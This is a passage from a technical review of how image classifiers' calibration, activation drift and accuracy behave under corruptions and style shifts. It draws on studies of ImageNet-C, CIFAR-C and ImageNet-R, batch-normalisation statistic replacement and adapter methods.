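where n_m is the number of images in bin m and N the total.

Suppose a network classifies 100 foggy photographs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90% and gets 42 right, an accuracy of 70%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 50% and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16%. Overconfidence accounts for 12 of these points and underconfidence for 4, but this split can't be recovered from the total. A network that gave every photograph a confidence of 60% and got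 76 right would also have a calibration error of 16%, all of it from underconfidence.

A network's accuracy can help show whether its calibration error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the overconfidence in a bin is at most the share of wrong answers there. Total overconfidence therefore cannot exceed the error rate and, similarly, total underconfidence cannot exceed the accuracy. If a network gets 95% of images right and has a calibration error of 14%, overconfidence can account for at most 5 of the 14 points, so at least 9 must be underconfidence.

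The gap between average confidence and accuracy also cannot exceed the calibration error, because overconfidence at some confidence levels partly cancels underconfidence at others. In the foggy example, average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 66%, a gap of only 8 points.

### Early measurements

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports confidence on clean images and on inputs from outside the training classes, but not on corrupted images. Its CIFAR-10 residual network misclassified 5% of the clean test images, with an average confidence of 80% on those errors. Its CIFAR-100 network misclassified 21%, with an average confidence of 66% on the errors. On photographs of scenes from new classes, average confidence was 72% for the CIFAR-10 network and 56% for the CIFAR-100 network. On random noise, it was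 77% for both.

Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, an average of 80% on the CIFAR-10 errors means that at least 60% of them had a confidence above 50%. The average does not show how many were above 90%. Confidence was still useful for ranking images, as a randomly chosen correctly classified CIFAR-10 image had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen misclassified one 93% of the time.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using corrupted images of known classes. They applied 16 corruptions at five severities each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as severity increased. They also tried several remedies, including temperature scaling with a constant chosen on clean images. The table shows calibration errors over the 80 conditions, in percent.

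| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Random units switched off, many runs averaged | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ten networks averaged | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but a temperature that suits clean images did not keep the network calibrated under strong corruption. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked best in the hardest conditions. When the networks disagree about an image, averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence of the combined prediction. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such benefit.

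Ovadia and colleagues also warn that a low calibration error can be worthless. A network that gave all ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10% for every image would have 10% accuracy, 10% confidence and zero calibration error. A network that reverts to this uniform guess under heavy noise could therefore look well calibrated.

### Differences between networks

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. On ImageNet-C, calibration error tended to grow with corruption severity, but more slowly in vision transformers and in MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, than in the other families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but better calibrated under strong corruption in most families.

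The amount of training data did not seem to explain the differences. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, that were first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, one network's calibration errors on clean images were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. They suspect architecture matters more.

They also found that the more accurate BiT models looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on the number of bins. This is partly due to chance. In a bin of 400 images, a perfectly calibrated network with an accuracy of 50% will typically show a gap of about 2 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.9 points at an accuracy of 95%. Using more bins puts fewer images in each, which makes these chance gaps larger, especially for less accurate networks. Differences of a point or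 two between studies that use different bins therefore mean little.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three older networks (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA) on 19 types of corruption. As the corruptions became more severe, calibration error rose in the older networks and fell in the newer ones.

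The newer networks are underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs, where ConvNeXt has an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for ViT-B/16. When a network is underconfident, a shift that lowers its accuracy more than its confidence can bring the two closer together. For example, if a corruption lowers accuracy from 86% to 60% and average confidence from 77% to 58%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks, though less in the newer ones. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

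Correcting the underconfidence on clean images can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted ones. For example, an image with two plausible classes whose logits differ by 1 gets a confidence of 73%. If the network is right on 88% of such images, temperature scaling with T = 0.5 doubles the difference and raises the confidence to the correct 88%. If fog then reduces the original difference to 0.5 and the accuracy to 62%, the unscaled confidence would match the accuracy at 62%, but temperature scaling would raise it to 73%. In EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5.

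Hekler and colleagues doubt that the newer networks are robust because of their architecture. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error. They credit the training method instead, particularly extensive pretraining on images similar to the test images. But their ViT-B/16 was also pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet and still behaved like the older networks, so the quantity of pretraining data is probably not the full explanation. They did not vary architecture, data augmentation and regularisation separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

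### Transformers and CLIP at severity 5

Sabour and colleagues provide recent calibration figures for each of the 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity. The table gives these figures, as percentages, for networks that they did not adapt to the corruptions.

| Network and benchmark | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10-C | 76.5 | 13.5 | 3.5 (impulse noise) | 22.1 (fog) |
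| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 61.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 (elastic distortion) | 19.1 (glass blur) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 55.5 | 11.5 | 2.7 (motion blur) | 48.1 (fog) |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10-C | 61.2 | 4.9 | 1.9 (motion blur) | 12.6 (Gaussian noise) |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | 35.8 | 6.3 | 1.0 (glass blur) | 12.0 (snow) |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | 25.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 (defocus blur) | 8.8 (elastic distortion) |

Average confidence must be low in many of these conditions. Under glass blur on ImageNet-C, the ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 35.6% and a calibration error of 5.0%, so its average confidence is between 31% and 41%. CLIP's average confidence over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions is between 22% and 30%. CLIP is better calibrated than the ViT-B/16 on these corruptions, but it classifies less than half as many images correctly.

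The ViT-B/16's 48.1% calibration error under fog is very unlikely to reflect extreme overconfidence, because the model classifies 65.7% of the foggy ImageNet images correctly. Overconfidence can therefore contribute at most 34.3 points, and at least 13.8 points must come from underconfidence. Even that split would require 100% confidence on every wrong answer and much lower confidence on many correct ones. If all bins err in the same direction, average confidence must be about 18%, since overconfidence in every bin would put it at an impossible 114%. The network therefore probably recognises about two thirds of the foggy photographs but gives its answers far too little confidence.

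Fog does not have this effect on every network. Calibration error under fog is only 5.4% for the same architecture on CIFAR-100-C and 1.7% for CLIP on ImageNet-C. The extreme fog value also raises the ViT-B/16's mean error on ImageNet-C, which falls from 11.5% to 8.9% when fog is excluded.

On CIFAR-10-C, the ViT-Tiny is clearly underconfident on some of the easiest images. Under increased brightness, its accuracy is 95.5% and its calibration error is 14.3%, so at least 9.8 points of that error are underconfidence. Under impulse noise, accuracy falls to 69.3% and calibration error to 3.5%. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy is 43.8% and calibration error is 11.3%. This could be the pattern Hekler and colleagues describe, in which confidence starts below accuracy, falls more slowly and ends up above it. But the Gaussian-noise figures fit an average confidence of either 55% or 33%, so they cannot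 confirm that the network has become overconfident.

The same ambiguity affects the ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100-C. Its calibration error is largest, between 16% and 19%, under Gaussian noise, shot noise, glass blur and pixelation, which all reduce accuracy to below 48%. The published numbers don't establish that the model is overconfident, though that seems the natural reading. For glass blur, they are consistent with an average confidence of either 67%, which would be overconfident, or 28%, which would be underconfident.

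### Sketches and other renditions

Style shifts have received less attention. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% on ImageNet-Sketch for models trained on ImageNet photographs, before any correction. If such a model classified a quarter of the sketches correctly, underconfidence could account for at most 25 points of the error, so overconfidence would account for at least 30. These errors are far larger than the typical ImageNet-C figures, although the difference may partly reflect how the models were trained.

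On ImageNet-R, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, and that the model families that did best on clean images still did best on renditions. They computed confidence from only the logits of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, which raises confidence whenever the other 800 classes have some of the probability. If the top class has 50%, the other ImageNet-R classes 10% and the excluded classes 40%, the confidence becomes 50/60, or 83%. Results computed from all 1,000 classes are therefore not comparable with theirs.

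There seem to be no published calibration figures on ImageNet-R for the newest large vision models. Hekler and colleagues tested two collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, but neither involves a change of style. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set collected in the same way as the original. On ImageNet-V2, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones.

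### Counting confident errors

Counting confident errors requires the number of images above a confidence threshold and the accuracy on those images. If a network is more than 90% confident on 4,000 of 10,000 blurred images and gets 85% of those 4,000 right, it makes 600 confident errors. Ovadia and colleagues plot both quantities for Gaussian blur of severity 3 but do not list the numbers.

The same study also tested rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and found that methods with similar accuracy can differ in how often they are confidently wrong. A network that learns a probability distribution for each weight, instead of a single value, was confidently wrong much less often than the other methods.

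The calibration errors that Sabour and colleagues report limit how many errors can be confident. They used 15 bins, so the top bin contains predictions with a confidence above 93.3%. A perfectly calibrated network would get at most 6.7% of these wrong, and any further errors in the bin add to the calibration error. Under motion blur on ImageNet-C, the ViT-B/16 misclassifies 46.9% of the images and has a calibration error of 2.7%. Its average confidence is therefore at most 55.8%, so the top bin can hold at most 60% of the images. Errors in this bin then make up at most 0.6 × 6.7 + 2.7, or about 6.7%, of all images, which is about one in seven of the network's errors.

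For CLIP, averaged over all ImageNet-C corruptions, the same calculation gives at most about one error in twelve. The limit is much looser when calibration is poor. Under frost, the ViT-B/16 could be confidently wrong on up to 27% of all images, although the true share may be far smaller.

### Confidence and distance, image by image

Even an exact count of confident errors would not show whether those images had drifted far. Average drift and average confidence would not show it either. For example, half of a set of foggy photographs might drift by 2 units and half by 10, while half get a confidence of 95% and half 35%. The averages are 6 units and 65% whether the photographs that drift furthest get the low confidence or the high confidence. Low confidence is a useful warning of drift in the first case, but it is misleading in the second, where it marks the photographs that drifted least.

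*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) comes closest to addressing this question. It measures the average distance from an image's penultimate features to those of its nearest neighbours in a held-out set, and converts this distance into a proximity score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the neighbours are closer. A network has "proximity bias" if its accuracy differs between images with the same confidence but different proximity. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) describes this bias as well documented and says that networks are systematically miscalibrated on images in sparsely populated regions.

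Temperature scaling leaves the bias largely unchanged. This makes sense because two images with the same logits get the same corrected confidence, however far they are from their neighbours in feature space. Using that distance alongside confidence can therefore give more information about likely errors than confidence alone.

Proximity bias concerns how accurate a network is at a given confidence and distance, not how many distant images have high confidence. No published study appears to plot confidence against activation distance for individual corrupted or restyled images. Sabour and colleagues compare drift with error rates, not confidence, and each point in their plot is an average over all images with one corruption at one severity.

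The experiment would be straightforward for ImageNet-C. For each image, one would record how far the penultimate features moved from those of the clean original, their distance to the nearest clean features, the classifier's confidence, and whether its answer was right. Sketches have no clean originals, so one could measure the distance to the nearest clean features but not the displacement.

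## Does the drift cause the errors?

Corruptions that move a network's activations further also tend to cause more errors. Part of this link is causal, because correcting the activations without changing the picture restores some of the lost accuracy. Replacing the batch-normalisation statistics of a ResNet-50 recovers about a third of the accuracy it loses on ImageNet-C, but far less of what it loses on paintings and sketches. Some of the link may arise because a corruption that destroys detail in a picture can both move the activations and cause a mistake, even if the movement itself does no harm.

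### Drift and error across 75 conditions

For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, Sabour and colleagues compared the relative drift of a ViT-B/16, averaged over all depths, with its error rate on the same images.

| Correlation between drift and error | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all 75 conditions | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Spearman (ranks only), all 75 conditions | 0.78 | 0.87 |
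| Pearson within a single severity | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Pearson after removing severity averages | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval for the row above | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.77 |

Drift and error both rise with severity, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. To remove this effect, Sabour and colleagues took each corruption's drift and error and subtracted the averages at the same severity. For example, if fog at severity 3 has a drift of 0.4 and an error rate of 50%, and the averages at that severity are 0.3 and 40%, fog's differences are +0.1 for drift and +10 points for error. The correlation between these differences is weaker but still clearly positive.

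The 75 points are not independent, since fog at severity 4, for example, closely resembles fog at severity 5. The intervals therefore come from a bootstrap over whole corruptions. Each round draws 15 corruptions at random with replacement, keeps all five severities of each, and recomputes the correlation. Each interval spans the middle 95% of the correlations from many rounds.

The intervals are wide because there are only 15 distinct corruptions. On ImageNet-C, drift would account for about 4% of the remaining variation in error if the correlation were 0.19, and 59% if it were 0.77. Sabour and colleagues also shuffled the drift values between corruptions, so that fog's five drift values might be paired with frost's five error rates. This test gave p < 0.01 on both benchmarks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the correlation.

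Subtracting severity averages does not make the corruptions equally strong, and a stronger one could increase both drift and error.

Schneider and colleagues found a similar correlation in ResNet-50, measuring drift as the normalised Wasserstein distance between clean and corrupted batch-normalisation statistics. Within a single corruption, a straight-line fit predicts accuracy from this distance to within about 1–2 percentage points. The errors are much larger when the line was fitted to a different corruption.

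### Estimating accuracy without labels

If drift predicts errors, it could be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tested this on thousands of artificial test sets. They gave the objects in labelled images new backgrounds, then applied three randomly chosen changes to each set, such as rotating the images or adjusting their brightness. Accuracy on each set had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 with the Fréchet distance between the set's penultimate-layer features and those of the training images.

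They then fitted a line to the artificial sets and used it to predict accuracy on real ones. For a digit classifier, the line predicted 26.3% on photographed house numbers, where the true accuracy was 25.5%, and 50.1% on a set of scanned digits, where it was 64.1%. For a classifier of 12 everyday objects, it predicted 79.8% on pictures from the Caltech collection, where the true accuracy was 93.4%. The Caltech features lay far from the training features, but most of that distance did not reduce accuracy. A simpler method, which counts the share of images with a confidence above 70%, predicted 93.3% for Caltech but only 10.1% for the house numbers.

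Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found that distance from the training data predicted accuracy just as poorly under ordinary corruption. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, two conditions with almost the same Fréchet distance, 223.4 and 224.0, had accuracies of 61.1% and 47.0%. Maximum mean discrepancy was no better a predictor, since conditions at distances of 87.6 and 88.4 had accuracies of 66.5% and 47.7%.

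This is consistent with the correlation of −0.91. When sets range from nearly clean to badly distorted, distance can rank them well by accuracy even if some sets at the same distance differ in accuracy by 14 points or more.

Xie and colleagues get better predictions from how far apart the classes are. They group the images by predicted class, since the true labels are unknown, and compute

S = log [ Σ_j m_j ‖μ̄ − μ_j‖² / (k − 1) ],

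where m_j is the number of images in group j, μ_j their average feature vector, μ̄ the average over all images and k the number of classes. This dispersion score accounts for about 97% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. How tightly each class clusters around its own average, by contrast, says little about accuracy.

The score depends on the length of the feature vectors as well as their separation. If a corruption halves every feature vector, S falls by log 4, or about 1.39, but if the output offsets are equal, no predicted class changes. Some of the score's success may therefore come from the feature weakening that Kang and colleagues observed.

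To explain why separation matters, Xie and colleagues cite an upper limit on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only these features. For two equally common classes, the limit is

0.5 / (1 + Δ/4),

where Δ measures the distance between the classes. It falls from 50% at Δ = 0 to 12.5% at Δ = 12. But the network has to use the output layer it already has, which may be far from the best one for the shifted features. Adding the same vector to every feature leaves Δ unchanged and can still push many images across a decision boundary.

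Other label-free methods use the classifier's outputs. One, described in *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023), learns a confidence threshold and estimates accuracy as the share of unlabelled images above it. *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications* (2023) uses the features instead, and relates their distance from the training set to accuracy on ImageNet-C. A good estimate from either kind of method is no evidence that drift causes the errors, because the quantity measured can track the damage to an image without contributing to the error.

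### Predicting failure from clean images alone

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether they could tell from the arrangement of clean activations which networks would do badly on other data. They did not measure drift. Their main results concern new classes, so those results serve here as a contrast. After training networks on CIFAR-10, they replaced the output layer and trained only the new layer on the classes of CIFAR-100.

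They describe the class clusters by an effective dimension D, an effective radius R and a utility Ψ between 0 and 1. A low Ψ means that the network compresses the clusters more than separating them requires. For P classes, these quantities determine how many random directions suffice to keep the classes separable at least half the time:

N = P·D / (Ψ (1 + 1/R²)).

With P = 10, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 56. Halving D halves N, so flatter clusters make the training classes easier to separate. But networks with a low D and Ψ tended to do worse on new classes, even when their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar. Chou and colleagues suspect that these networks rely on too few features.

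They also compared pairs of ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. The network with the higher D and Ψ did better on new classes in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37%.

The pattern does not hold for corruptions of known classes, where clean test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one. So the study does not support the idea that compressed clusters make a network vulnerable to fog or noise.

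### Replacing the batch-normalisation statistics

Changing the activations directly tests cause better than a correlation does. Schneider and colleagues replaced the means and variances stored in a ResNet-50 with values computed from corrupted images, without changing any weights or using labels. When they computed these values from 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%.

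Eight images were enough to reach 48.6%. With so few, they mix the old and new values:

μ = (N μ_s + n μ_t) / (N + n),

where μ_s is the stored mean, μ_t the mean over the n corrupted images, and N sets how much weight the stored value keeps. The variance follows the same rule. If the stored mean is 2.0, eight foggy images average 1.2 and N is 16, the layer uses 1.73. Even a single image lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4.

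The improvement appeared in all 25 architectures tested and was usually around 10 points of mean corruption error. It also brought the error of the batch-normalised ResNet-50 below that of the group-normalised version, which stores no statistics (62.2 against 72.4). Schneider and colleagues suggest that the group-normalised network's activations shift too, but that the shift is spread through its weights, where it is harder to correct.

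This is fairly strong evidence that wrong statistics cause some of the errors. Replacing the statistics only rescales and shifts each channel, which cannot restore detail that the corruption removed, so the information behind the recovered answers must still have been in the corrupted images. In Schneider and colleagues' figures, corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 39.2%, and the new statistics recover 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or 31%. These figures make it hard to accept their stronger claim that differences in means and variances can mostly explain the loss of accuracy.

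The gain also depends on the network's training data. For a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, new statistics lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same architecture scored 51.7 with its stored statistics and 51.6 with new ones. New statistics made a still larger version worse, raising its error from 45.7 to 47.3.

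Schneider and colleagues conclude that training on so many images can remove the shift in means and variances. The shift may instead remain but do no harm because the later layers have become robust to it. Both explanations fit the vanished gain. Either way, outdated statistics cannot explain why the pretrained networks still misclassify many corrupted images.

### Renditions, odd viewpoints and mixed corruptions

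The table shows how new statistics affect ResNet-50's performance on other test sets. These include ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds.

| Test set | Accuracy with stored statistics (%) | Accuracy with new statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2 | 50.7 |
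| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| ObjectNet | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet-A | below 1 | below 1 |

ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 92% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R itself, new statistics raise its accuracy by 3.9 points, which is only about 7% of the accuracy lost to the change of style. The gain appears only when the statistics come from more than 32 images. Networks trained with heavy data augmentation also improve, by up to 5.3 points.

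Schneider and colleagues interpret the results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as a sign that the main problem on those datasets is which features the networks have learned to use. The second row of the table weakens this inference. It uses the same kinds of corrupted images as the first row, but in random order, and almost all the gain disappears. The statistics are still wrong for each foggy or noisy image, but an average over many corruptions is right for none of them. A small gain on a varied test set therefore does not show that wrong statistics are harmless. ImageNet-R mixes tattoos, toys and embroidery, so correcting one style at a time might help more.

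Group normalisation avoids the averaging problem because it works on one image at a time. It reaches 42.7% on the mixed corruptions, 38.8% on ImageNet-R and 29.2% on ObjectNet. This is better than new batch statistics on two of the three sets, but most of the errors remain on all three.

Some benefit remains when corruptions are mixed. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, measured calibration with up to 19 corruption types at once and found that statistics from the test images still did better than the stored ones. The improvement levels off at about 100 images per batch.

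### Adapters that pull activations back

Batch-normalisation statistics capture only two numbers per channel. Sabour and colleagues tried a more flexible correction for transformers. They freeze the network and add small trainable branches, called adapters, to some of its linear layers. A layer that computed Wx + b now computes

Wx + b + αABx,

where A and B are narrow matrices of rank 4 and α is a single number that sets the strength of the correction. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, A and B have 6,144 entries together, compared with 589,824 in W.

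In one version of the method, the adapted network receives a corrupted image x̃ and the original network receives the clean image x. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖h_l(x̃) − h⁰_l(x)‖² + λ‖o(x̃) − o⁰(x)‖²,

where h_l is the average patch vector after block l, o the output scores, and the superscript 0 marks the original network. Two further terms keep the correction small and discourage changes to clean images. A second version needs no clean images. It makes corrupted images worse and trains the adapters to undo the additional damage.

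In the main tests, adapters were trained on 14 corruptions and tested on the fifteenth at severity 5. The version with clean targets raised the average accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 61.6% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100-C, with α adjusted on each test batch, and from 55.5% to 60.7% on ImageNet-C. But accuracy fell on some corruptions. Without clean targets, it fell from 54.1% to 45.3% under impulse noise on CIFAR-100-C, and even with clean targets, it fell by about two points under fog on ImageNet-C. FOA, an earlier method that adjusts prompts and activations during testing, reached 66.1% on ImageNet-C.

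A held-out corruption may still be very similar to some in the training set, as Gaussian noise is to shot and impulse noise. The same problem affects a second test, in which a single set of adapters was trained on all 15 standard corruptions and evaluated on the four extra ones. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 with clean targets and a fixed α.

| Spare corruption | CIFAR-100-C, before (%) | CIFAR-100-C, after (%) | ImageNet-C, before (%) | ImageNet-C, after (%) |
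|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 38.8 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 70.6 | 84.4 | 44.9 | 54.9 |
| Spatter | 85.3 | 86.4 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Saturation | 80.7 | 81.8 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The adapters' large gains are on speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble corruptions in the training set. They add only about one point of accuracy on spatter and saturation, which don't obviously resemble any training corruption. These two also lowered accuracy less to begin with, so there was less to recover. The adapters clearly transfer to similar corruptions, but it is doubtful whether they transfer to very different ones.

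Sabour and colleagues offer a theoretical limit on how much worse the match with clean activations and outputs can become on new corruptions. If the remaining mismatches during training follow a normal distribution with d dimensions and variance σ² in each, the average squared mismatch grows by at most

2σ² (√(dκ) + κ),

where κ is the KL divergence between the test and training mismatches. With d = 10,000, σ² = 1 and κ = 100, the average could rise from 10,000 to 12,200. Sabour and colleagues caution that a limit on the mismatch does not guarantee better accuracy.

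The accuracy gains do not prove that hidden drift caused the errors, because the second term of the training loss matches the outputs directly, and an adapter could learn to reproduce the clean scores from that term alone. In a transformer whose output layer reads the class token, that term may even account for most of the gains, since the hidden term covers only the average of the other vectors.

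Training one set of adapters with λ = 0 and another with only the output term would separate the two effects, but Sabour and colleagues report no such comparison. In their plots, the paths of corrupted images do move closer to those of clean images. It would also help to know whether accuracy improves most on the corruptions where drift falls most.

### Higher accuracy with worse calibration

Adaptation can make a network more accurate but its confidence less trustworthy. Sabour and colleagues compared their adapters with PEA, which brings the feature statistics of intermediate layers closer to those of clean images, and with BITTA, which adjusts CLIP's normalisation layers during testing. All figures are averages at severity 5, in percent.

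| Network and benchmark | Rival method | Accuracy, before → after rival | Calibration error, before → after rival | Calibration error, fixed adapters | Calibration error, α adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10-C | PEA | 76.5 → 83.7 | 13.5 → 11.4 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | PEA | 61.6 → 75.7 | 10.1 → 18.0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | PEA | 55.5 → 64.5 | 11.5 → 33.4 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
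| CLIP, CIFAR-10-C | BITTA | 61.2 → 74.8 | 4.9 → 13.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | BITTA | 35.8 → 42.6 | 6.3 → 14.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | BITTA | 25.7 → 31.9 | 4.1 → 18.0 | 4.5 | 12.9 |

The two rival methods raise accuracy in all six cases and worsen calibration in five. The adapters trained with clean targets, shown in the last two columns, are better calibrated than the rivals in almost every case, but on ImageNet-C they leave the ViT-B/16 worse calibrated than it is without adaptation.

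One cause is training the network to reduce entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities across classes. Methods such as BITTA do this on unlabelled test images. With two classes, moving from 70% and 30% to 95% and 5% lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.20, whether or not the favoured class is right. Under elastic distortion on ImageNet-C, BITTA leaves CLIP with an accuracy of 22.7% and a calibration error of 23.4%. A calibration error larger than the accuracy must include some overconfidence. If CLIP is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 46%, twice its accuracy.

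Adaptation does not always produce overconfident errors. PEA is underconfident in at least some conditions. Under fog on ImageNet-C, its accuracy is 72.9% and its calibration error is 40.0%. Only 27.1% of its answers are wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 27.1 points of the calibration error, and at least 12.9 points must come from underconfidence.

Adjusting α also works by lowering entropy, and its effect varies similarly. It reduces the calibration error of the ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C from 17.8% to 13.0%, but nearly triples that of CLIP, from 4.5% to 12.9%. Higher confidence would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy in an underconfident network and widen it in an overconfident one.

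PEA moves feature statistics closer to their clean values and raises accuracy by 9 points on ImageNet-C, yet the calibration error almost triples. This suggests that drift alone does not explain both the wrong answers and the misplaced confidence. If it did, moving the activations back should fix both.

### Harmless drift, lost detail and the remaining errors

When a network classifies a clean photograph correctly but a foggy copy incorrectly, the features entering its output layer must have changed, because the output layer itself has not. In this weak sense, drift causes every new error. It is harder to determine whether correcting the activations would restore the right answer.

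Copying the clean photograph's features into the network while it processes the foggy copy would restore the clean answer every time. This would prove little, because those features include details that the fog may have erased. New batch-normalisation statistics and adapters are better tests because they have no access to the clean original when they run.

Activations can move without causing errors, most obviously when they move within the null space of the output layer. The Caltech pictures are a practical example. Changes in feature size may also matter little, since restoring the original sizes hardly changed average accuracy in Guglielmo and Masana's test on CIFAR-10-C.

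Corruption can cause errors by removing detail that the classifier needs. Suppose heavy pixelation makes the breed impossible to identify in 40% of pictures of retrievers and Labradors. Even a perfect classifier would have to guess on those pictures and would get about half of them wrong, or about 20% of all the pictures. Heavier pixelation would move the activations further and raise the error rate, so drift and errors would be correlated, but no correction to the activations could prevent these errors.

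However, lost detail cannot explain all of ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 gets 60.8% of the corrupted images wrong with its stored statistics. The best network that Schneider and colleagues tested, a ResNeXt-101 trained with two kinds of data augmentation, classifies 70.3% of the corrupted images correctly with new statistics. It must therefore be right on at least half of the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong (31.1% of all the corrupted images), so those images still contain enough detail to identify the object. New statistics raise ResNet-50's accuracy by only 11.5 points, so many of its remaining errors probably come from limits on what its weights can extract from a corrupted image.

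Another experiment in the same paper separates wrong statistics from lost detail more cleanly. Schneider and colleagues gave networks statistics from corrupted images and tested them on clean photographs. These photographs had lost no detail, but the error rate still rose with the distance between the two sets of statistics. So a mismatch in the statistics can cause errors by itself, at least when an experimenter creates it. The experiment does not show what share of the errors on real foggy pictures comes from such a mismatch.

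Even when ResNet-50 uses the right statistics for each corruption, it makes more mistakes on the corruptions that had shifted its statistics most. This pattern is compatible with two explanations. Correcting the means and variances may leave the harmful part of the drift in place, such as changed correlations between channels or images that move into the wrong class cluster. The corruptions that shift the statistics most may also destroy the most detail in the images.

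The direct evidence for style changes is mainly ResNet-50's 3.9-point gain on ImageNet-R. Sabour and colleagues tested their adapters only on corruptions, and the version with clean targets could not learn from web sketches because they have no matching photographs. Style transfer could supply the missing pairs by repainting photographs, but Lin and colleagues found that such pictures contain fine patterns that real paintings lack.

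## Can learned features still be interpreted after the shift?

Researchers often explain a classifier by assigning meanings to its parts. If one entry of the activation vector (a unit) is high for photographs of old buildings, they may label it "old buildings". They derive these labels from clean images, so applying them to a sketch or a noisy photograph assumes that they still hold. Some labels still hold after a change of colour or style, but a strong activation is not enough to tell which. Labels for directions in activation space depend on the same assumption. A single direction can be enough to detect noise or blur, but removing it restores little of the accuracy lost to the corruption.

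### How a label can fail

A unit's weights stay the same when the images shift, so it computes the same function of the pixels for a sketch as for a photograph. Its label is a person's guess about that function, and several guesses may fit the clean images equally well. For example, a unit labelled "fur" might respond to any dense pattern of fine lines, and nobody would notice if most such patterns in the photographs were fur.

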